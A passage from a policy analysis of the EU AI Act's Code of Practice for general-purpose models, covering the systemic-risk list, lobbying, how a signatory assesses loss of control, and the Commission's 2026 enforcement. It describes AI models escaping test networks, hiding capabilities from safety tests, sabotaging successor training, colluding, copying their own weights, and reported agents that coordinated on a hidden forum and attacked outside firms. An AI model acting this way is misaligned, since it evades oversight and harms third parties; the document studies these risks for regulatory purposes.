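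They made two legal arguments. The first was that the chairs had confused which models belong in the upper tier with which risks their providers must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities determine whether it belongs in the tier, but that the provider of any model in the tier must assess every kind of risk in the definition, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which a platform's size determines whether it has duties but does not limit which risks it must examine.

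This reading explains why legislators mentioned bias in Recital 110. But Benifei and colleagues quote the definition only from the words "to public health" onward. They leave out its opening, which says that a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The chairs relied on that phrase. The signatories answer this point only indirectly, by saying that the risks of a designated model need no "further narrowing".

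Their second argument, for which they cited judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, was that only legislators may decide the essential elements of a law. This would be decisive if the Code could change the Act, but the chairs had already stated in the drafts that gaps in the Code did not release providers from their legal duties. A company that ignored discrimination could therefore still be in breach of Article 55. The practical objection is better, because companies follow a code to avoid having to work out for themselves what the law means, and few will assess a risk marked as optional. The chairs had seen part of this problem in December, when they wrote that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers and that the list might belong in the AI Office's guidelines instead.

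The letter deserves some weight as evidence of what the negotiators meant. The signatories came from four political groups and included Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the governments. Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn had both favoured lighter rules for model makers in 2023, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how strict the deal was. But the signatories were recalling a deal made fifteen months earlier, no government signed, and a court would start from the agreed text of Article 3.

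### The case for a short list and the case for a long one

The chairs gave two reasons for the change in the third draft. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they had found some serious risks "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They added that the Code allowed providers to assess other risks, because they did not want to limit the list too narrowly while uncertainty was high.

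The argument for concentrating the Code on catastrophic risks is that other rules neglect them. If a bank's software rejects applicants because of their origin, the applicants can complain, equality bodies and data protection authorities can investigate, and a court can award damages. But if a model teaches someone to make a pathogen, no authority becomes involved until people are ill, and no other EU law requires the developer to check beforehand. Models also acquire this dangerous knowledge only once they are capable enough, so the few companies at the frontier are the first, and often the only ones, able to find it. A provider that had to examine every social effect of its model might spread its best testers too thinly and miss a dangerous capability.

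Civil society organisations disputed the argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the first draft of the Code heavily favoured "catastrophic" and "existential" risks (CDT, 2024). It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons compared with existing technology, so it thought providers' limited capacity would go to the wrong problems. Both sides argued from limited resources but disagreed about the evidence.

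In CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the group went through the laws that were supposed to cover the remaining risks:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems bind the firm that builds a product on the model. That firm must reduce risks it can deal with through its own design, and it usually cannot retrain the model.
- Data protection law applies to AI models in ways that regulators still assess case by case.
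- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users a month in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers designated gatekeepers and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

This means that the makers of recruitment tools would each have to deal with the bias in the Lyon company's model without being able to remove it, much as the Future of Life Institute had warned in 2022. CDT's list shows that the other laws leave a gap at the level of the model. It does not show that the gap is as wide as the one for biological weapons, since victims of discrimination have some remedies further down the chain.

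CDT responded to the word "specific" partly by citing research on prejudice against African American English. The research found that larger language models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If a harm to people's rights gets worse with scale, it is harder to argue that it is unrelated to the most advanced capabilities. Smaller models showed the prejudice too, so a strict reading of the definition would still exclude it, along with many other risks.

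Manipulation is on the mandatory list although people can run a propaganda campaign with modest models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that manipulation depends too much on context to evaluate meaningfully in the model alone. It thought discrimination was better grounded in specific accounts of harm, although it also had doubts about measuring discrimination in a model. The chairs could defend including manipulation and leaving out discrimination by saying that advanced models make manipulation much worse and discrimination only somewhat worse, but they did not publish evidence for this comparison.

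CDT also pointed out the consequences of making a risk optional. The third draft required companies to define an unacceptable level for each mandatory risk and to have a process for deciding not to release a model that reached it. It also provided for independent external assessors, but they did not have to examine risks that the company had not identified. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants added that companies could refuse to tell downstream firms about optional risks the companies had not selected. Everyone who relied on a biased model would then find the bias harder to detect.

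The two sides disagreed less than their letters suggest. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a model can afford to test it for bias as well as for weapons, so scarce attention is a weak reason to make testing for discrimination optional. The legal argument based on the word "specific" is stronger, and on that point the critics disagree as much with the definition legislators adopted as with the chairs.

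### Companies and the American government

Companies also disagreed about which risks to list. Hugging Face agreed with the civil society groups that the first draft discounted likely harms in favour of remote ones. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" and complained that the drafters had counted automated AI research as a risk when it could at most contribute to one. It wanted more attention to unintended failures of systems that many people depend on, such as the worldwide computer outage of 2024, which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused. If software makers come to rely on AI-written code, a similar failure could happen without malicious use or loss of control.

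Hugging Face had a commercial interest in this criticism, since it speaks for small and open-source developers. It argued that these developers can share the work of studying well-documented harms, but that only large companies can afford elaborate tests for dangers that lack scientific consensus.

It also suggested that the list took this form because the chairs needed measures that large developers might accept, and several of those developers had already published safety frameworks built around the same few topics. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The four mandatory risks in the final Code are the same, except that loss of control replaces model autonomy. The G7 code and the companies' White House commitments had covered much of the same ground before OpenAI's framework, so the similarity does not prove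 that the chairs copied a company, but it does mean that the large developers had little reason to resist this part of the Code.

Industry did press for a narrower text in general. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the chairs to keep closer to the scope of the Act and avoid "significant expansions". In March the chairs explained that they had refocused on what the Act's definition covers, which addresses a complaint of this kind. Lobbyists, lawyers or both could have led them to make that change.

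The American government opposed the Code more broadly. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and he criticised European regulation of technology. In April Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had urged the Commission and several governments not to adopt the Code in its current form. American pressure may explain why the chairs made assessing discrimination risks optional four weeks after Vance's speech, as his government was hostile to much anti-bias policy at home, but the only direct evidence for this is the timing.

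### What the final text gave back

The final *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four "specified" systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The eight negotiators had wanted discrimination put back on the list. The chairs left it off, but they changed how a company must treat risks that are not listed.

The third draft listed the remaining risks for "potential consideration". Under the final text, the company "will draw upon" them when it lists the risks its model might pose. The examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and the final text adds public mental health and the concentration of power. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) accordingly says signatories "must" identify such risks. The chairs also expanded the possible sources of systemic risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent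 and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

The Lyon company would therefore have to consider its biased ranking before dismissing it. The company could still dismiss it, because the first of the chapter's three essential characteristics of a systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The critics got a better procedure, but the chairs kept this test, which had led them to shorten the list.

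In their statement on publication, the chairs defended that test as the "core component" of the legal definition. They said they had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They thought the computing threshold might soon cover too many models and should change. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say which parts of the list these had affected.

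The Code of Practice goes further than legislators did in one respect, by naming a recital after the precautionary principle. Under this recital, the principle applies particularly to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data, and signatories should consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. This partly answers the complaint that loss of control is speculative, since a company should then anticipate capabilities its next model will probably have.

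Under a second recital, companies are to resolve doubts about the list by considering the "probability and severity" of the harm, as in the Act's definition of risk. The Code therefore contains both ways of arguing from catastrophe. Neither excludes discrimination, which is highly probable and may have many victims.

### Did effective altruism shape the list?

Some critics suspected that the effective altruism movement, rather than the Act, had set the priorities. The movement advocates using evidence and calculation to do the most good, and many of its followers regard human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, as one of the most important problems. The news service MLex raised the question in the headline *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* and described the movement as competing to decide which risks AI governance should put first.

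AlgorithmWatch has set out the more detailed case against the effective altruism movement's influence on AI policy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of a project by effective altruists, has given $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the movement had access to a legislator. They do not claim that the movement shaped the Code, and a placement in the Senate is weak evidence about the thirteen experts working for the Commission.

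The drafts contain better evidence. In December 2024 the chairs suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a company must put certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability. Bengio and more than twenty co-authors had called for "if-then" commitments in the journal *Science* that May, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used the phrase in the title of a paper in September. The phrase is distinctive and recent, so it very probably came from this circle. But it describes a method that would work just as well for other risks, such as discrimination.

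Another unusual phrase, "non-human welfare", appears in the second and third drafts and in the final text. Animal welfare has a place in the EU treaties, but "non-human" is wider and could include AI systems capable of suffering, a possibility that effective altruists discuss more than most people do. The Future of Life Institute's taxonomy of November 2024 had a similar category. The final Code lists non-human welfare among the examples that a company may consider and dismiss, along with non-discrimination and privacy. This is some evidence that effective altruists did not control the list, since non-human welfare is one of their most characteristic concerns.

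In December, the drafters used four international documents to decide which risks had wide recognition. One was the interim report of an expert panel on AI safety that Bengio chaired, which could make the process look circular to someone already suspicious of it. But the panel's full report of January 2025 also treated privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks, and CDT cited it against the third draft for that reason.

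The simplest reply to the charge is that legislators had already put weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control into Recital 110 of the AI Act. The movement most plausibly influenced the inclusion of loss of control, though it probably did so earlier, through the debates that produced the Bletchley Declaration.

Effective altruism explains the absence of discrimination much less well. The chairs' first two drafts made it mandatory to cover discrimination, though any chair who cared only about extreme risks could have left it out then. They dropped this requirement after companies asked for a text closer to the Act, and they gave a legal reason that relied on a definition from the 2023 trilogue.

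Loi and colleagues also object to longtermist arithmetic, whoever uses it. Like CEPS, they complain that it makes any present harm look negligible, and they add that it makes opinions about events that have never happened look precise. The criticism is fair, but nothing in the Code requires a company to count future generations.

Loi and colleagues also suggest that people who calculate risks prefer short causal chains, which are easier to model, and so overlook longer ones. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves societies unable to cooperate against threats to their existence. If such a chain is plausible, even someone who cared only about catastrophe would have a reason to put risks to rights on the mandatory list. Loi and colleagues admit that showing how much this bias matters would take empirical research.

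## The final Code of Practice and its enforcement

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of July 2025 agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the chapter into ten commitments, most of which either prepare for that decision or deal with its consequences.

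### What a signatory has to do

Suppose the Lyon company is training a new model that will pass 10^25 FLOP and can write and run software for hours without supervision. It starts by writing a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The framework sets out the levels of risk at which the company will act, the protections it will add at each level and who is responsible. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy.

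Next, the company compiles its own list of risks and adds the four that the chairs made mandatory, including loss of control. For each risk, it writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen.

In the analysis, the company collects existing information, for example from research papers and incident databases. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Then it estimates how probable and severe the harm is.

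Independent evaluators normally take part in the tests before release. A company can do without them if its model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must justify this to the AI Office. After release, it must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate when they publish their findings. The Code is stricter here than the law, whose negotiators agreed in 2023 to let companies choose between internal and external testing.

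If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it adds protections and repeats the assessment. It might filter the training data or at first give only vetted users access to the model. Until the risks are acceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it. The Act contains no such requirement.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report on its decision. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The company must submit it by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The release doesn't require the Office's approval, and the Office may get the full evidence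 after customers are using the model.

### Loss of control in one model

The Code's definition of loss of control applies when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss is temporary and nobody is hurt.

The Lyon company first looks at what its model can do. The Code lists 14 capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. Those relevant here include working autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, automating AI research, and recognising that someone is testing it. The company then looks at how the model tends to behave. The Code lists ten of these "propensities", including harmful resistance to having its goals changed, "power-seeking", collusion with other AI models, and "lawlessness".

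A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. It may be able to copy itself to another computer but never try, while a weaker model may keep trying to get round its restrictions and fail. Propensities are also harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. The drafters knew of this problem, and their definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

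The drafters left the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the company. The Lyon company might write these:

- During a hacking test, the model finds a gap in its sealed test network and breaks into another firm's server, because the solution may be stored there.
- The model recognises the safety tests and hides what it can do, so the company releases it with weak protections.
- Engineers use the model to help train its successor, and it introduces flaws that they don't notice.

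To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company needs at least one measurable level, or "tier", that the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable, it may choose another kind of criterion, except for the four mandatory risks.

Suppose the company decides that the first scenario becomes unacceptable without extra protections once the model escapes from a sealed test network in 20% of attempts. The model escapes in 12% of attempts in the company's own tests and in 16% when tested by outside evaluators, who are better at drawing out a model's abilities. The company must then add a safety margin for weaknesses in the testing and for improvements after it. If its earlier models became a third better at such tasks once customers connected them to new tools, the figure rises to about 21%. The company has to treat the tier as reached, although no test has shown more than 16%. It could then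 cut off the model's internet access during tests, have staff watch the model's actions live, and assess it again.

The weak point is that the company chose the 20% figure itself. It must justify the number, but the Code sets no maximum, so a less cautious company could choose 50% for the same test and release the same model unchanged. The AI Office can object only after it receives the framework, and it has no agreed scale for judging the number.

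The security rules are unusually direct about loss of control. A signatory must protect its model against "insider threats", which the drafters define to include AI models as well as people. The definition covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company's storage.

### Where the Code relies on probability and where on precaution

Every signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, as in expected-value reasoning, but need not multiply them. The drafters accept a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

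The last format can be applied to loss of control, but the result is not very helpful. If the Lyon company put the chance of a serious escape at between 0.1% and 1% and the damage at between €1 billion and €10 billion, its expected loss would lie between €1 million and €100 million, a range wide enough to justify almost any budget for protection. Euros are also a poor unit for the outcome the signatories of the extinction statement feared.

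The estimate doesn't have to determine the decision either. Companies define tiers by what a model can do, and can choose to add estimates of risk or evidence about propensities. The Lyon company's model can therefore reach a tier even when nobody can say how likely it is to misbehave. Both this approach and the safety margin are precautionary. The recital on the precautionary principle covers the earlier stage, when a company decides which risks to look for and has to extrapolate from current trends.

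The drafters also limited the precaution. They call for scrutiny proportionate to the risk and encourage targeted protections, such as those that reduce the danger from biological weapons without making a model much less useful for medicine. This partly addresses CEPS's complaint about neglected benefits.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Aleph Alpha also signed. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests France and Germany had defended in 2023, thus accepted a much heavier procedure than the model cards their governments had proposed. However, Aleph Alpha's models probably did not use enough computing power to be in the upper tier.

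Google signed the Code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned in July 2025 that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe, citing departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the most demanding in the Code. It said that it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The choice was consistent with Musk's public position, since he had signed the pause letter. It also spared xAI, which trains on large amounts of other people's text, from the Code's copyright commitments.

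Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't name the measures, so it is unclear whether he objected to the tests for loss of control. Meta remained bound by the Act and has to show by other means that it complies.

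Signing the Code may have led Google to expand its safety framework. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind set warning levels for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and took what it later called an exploratory approach to models that deceive their operators. In September 2025, less than two months after Google announced that it would sign the Code, Google DeepMind added a warning level for harmful manipulation. It also extended the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations".

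The February version of Google's framework covered all of the Code's four risks except manipulation, and the phrase about operators nearly matches the Code's definition of loss of control. This is good evidence that the Code, or its drafts, influenced the framework. But companies had also commented on the drafts, and Google was already studying manipulation, so the Code may only have hastened a change that Google would have made anyway.

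### A year of duties without powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime.

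This gap became awkward in 2026, when Anthropic let only selected companies use Mythos, a model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed governments. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access, while the British AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The companies decided whether the regulator could see their models. OpenAI, by contrast with Anthropic, offered the Commission access to its own cyber model. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

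Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose the fines that the negotiators agreed in 2023. The maximum of 3% of turnover would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion, close to the €890 million the Commission fined Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act.

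The AI Office has a small staff for such work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 people work on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36.

### The incidents of 2026 and the requests for information

In July 2026, days before these powers began, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test. About 700 of them, running on two models, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a hidden forum while pursuing the test's goals. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

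The victim of the first attack had complained in 2024 that loss of control had no clear definition. The final Code defines it, and the attack fits the definition because OpenAI's staff were for a time not reliably directing their agents. But OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and the attack was nothing like the permanent loss of control that the pause letter had warned about.

The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August. The table compares them with those of November.

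| Date | Recipients | Subject | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | Suggested by the timing and the subjects |
| Late August 2026 | About 20 other companies | Copyright and training data | None |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Every case in which a model escaped, effects in the EU, changes made since | Explicit |

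The numbers for August come from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives more than 30 recipients for the copyright requests alone, but that is probably the total for both groups.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which broke the news of the August requests, links them to the incidents because they came only weeks later, but the link is the journalist's own. By mid-September, a Commission spokesman was discussing the requests and the incidents together, and said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission might well have asked the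 same questions about security without the attack, since it had just gained the power to do so and the Code covers all three subjects.

There is no such doubt about the November requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes them as requests "on recent loss-of-control incidents". The Commission was applying a term from AI safety research to events that had actually happened. Legislators had included the idea only in a recital, and in different words.

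Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

Her remark points to a weakness in the Code's reporting rules. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights. It has two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and longer for most other harms. The deadline runs only from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report long after an incident and still meet the deadline. If a model resisted a shutdown but harmed nobody, the incident would probably count only as a "near miss". The company might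 then have to update its report on the model, but it would have no deadline in days.

Virkkunen also said the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. The Code requires this, but the Act lets developers choose. If a company that hasn't signed the Code tests its models only internally, the Commission will have to argue that adequate testing requires outside experts.

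It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think its research exemption excludes testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code supports her view, as signatories promise to manage risks during development too, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. OpenAI or Anthropic would have the strongest claim to the exemption if the agents ran on a model that was not yet on the market. It would be hard to argue that a model already on sale was being used solely for research.

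Press reports disagree on how far the Commission has gone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described both companies as under investigation in October. Constantin, who had not verified the report, adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found these insufficient. In November, Virkkunen called requests for information the first step and investigations a possible next step, so the Commission had probably not opened formal proceedings.

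### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change model providers' duties or the start date of the Commission's powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, now apply from August 2028. The official reasons for the delays were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

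For general-purpose AI, the main effects are on systems built with the models. Providers of generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. Since that date, the Act has also banned systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office, which supervises the models, also oversees systems that a model's maker builds on its own model. The distinction between models and systems that France, Germany and Italy relied on in 2023 therefore matters less, at least for companies like OpenAI that sell both.

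The delay weakens one of the reasons for the short list of risks in the Code. The chairs had made assessing discrimination optional partly because other parts of the Act would deal with it better. The rules for recruitment software, which matter most to the Lyon company's biased ranking, will now take effect more than two years after the duties for models. The delay was not meant to favour catastrophic risks, but the EU can already fine a company for failing to assess loss of control, while the makers of recruitment tools still have no duty under the Act to check for bias.

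### Incidents and catastrophe in the officials' arguments

In 2023 von der Leyen read the extinction sentence to Parliament. When reporters asked Virkkunen in October 2026 about industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, she said such statements could be part of the companies' marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Kayser-Bril had made the same accusation, but Virkkunen added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

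Virkkunen based her own case on what has already happened. She argued that fierce competition may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough, and that the incidents show developers who could not control their own services. She placed the present risks mainly in cybersecurity. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she also argued from current abilities, saying that advanced AI can produce attacks in minutes or hours that would take human experts much longer, and at a fraction of the cost. She mentioned biological weapons and terrorists as future risks.

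There is less evidence about members of Parliament. The staffing figures in Agence Europe were given in reply to a question that followed the news about Mythos, so whoever asked it was also reacting to a particular model.

Incidents help the Commission legally because, under the Pfizer ruling, a purely hypothetical risk could not justify precaution. Since July 2026 it has been much harder for a provider to call a model's escape hypothetical. But an attack on one company does not show that a model could do lasting, large-scale damage, so officials still have to extrapolate, as the Code's precautionary recital allows.

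The scientific panel does some of that work. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, its 60 members include Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, who all helped write the Safety and Security chapter. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel discussed the incidents, whether people will still be able to monitor what models do, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors. Its members then contributed questions to the November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered escapes that had already happened and what the companies had changed since.
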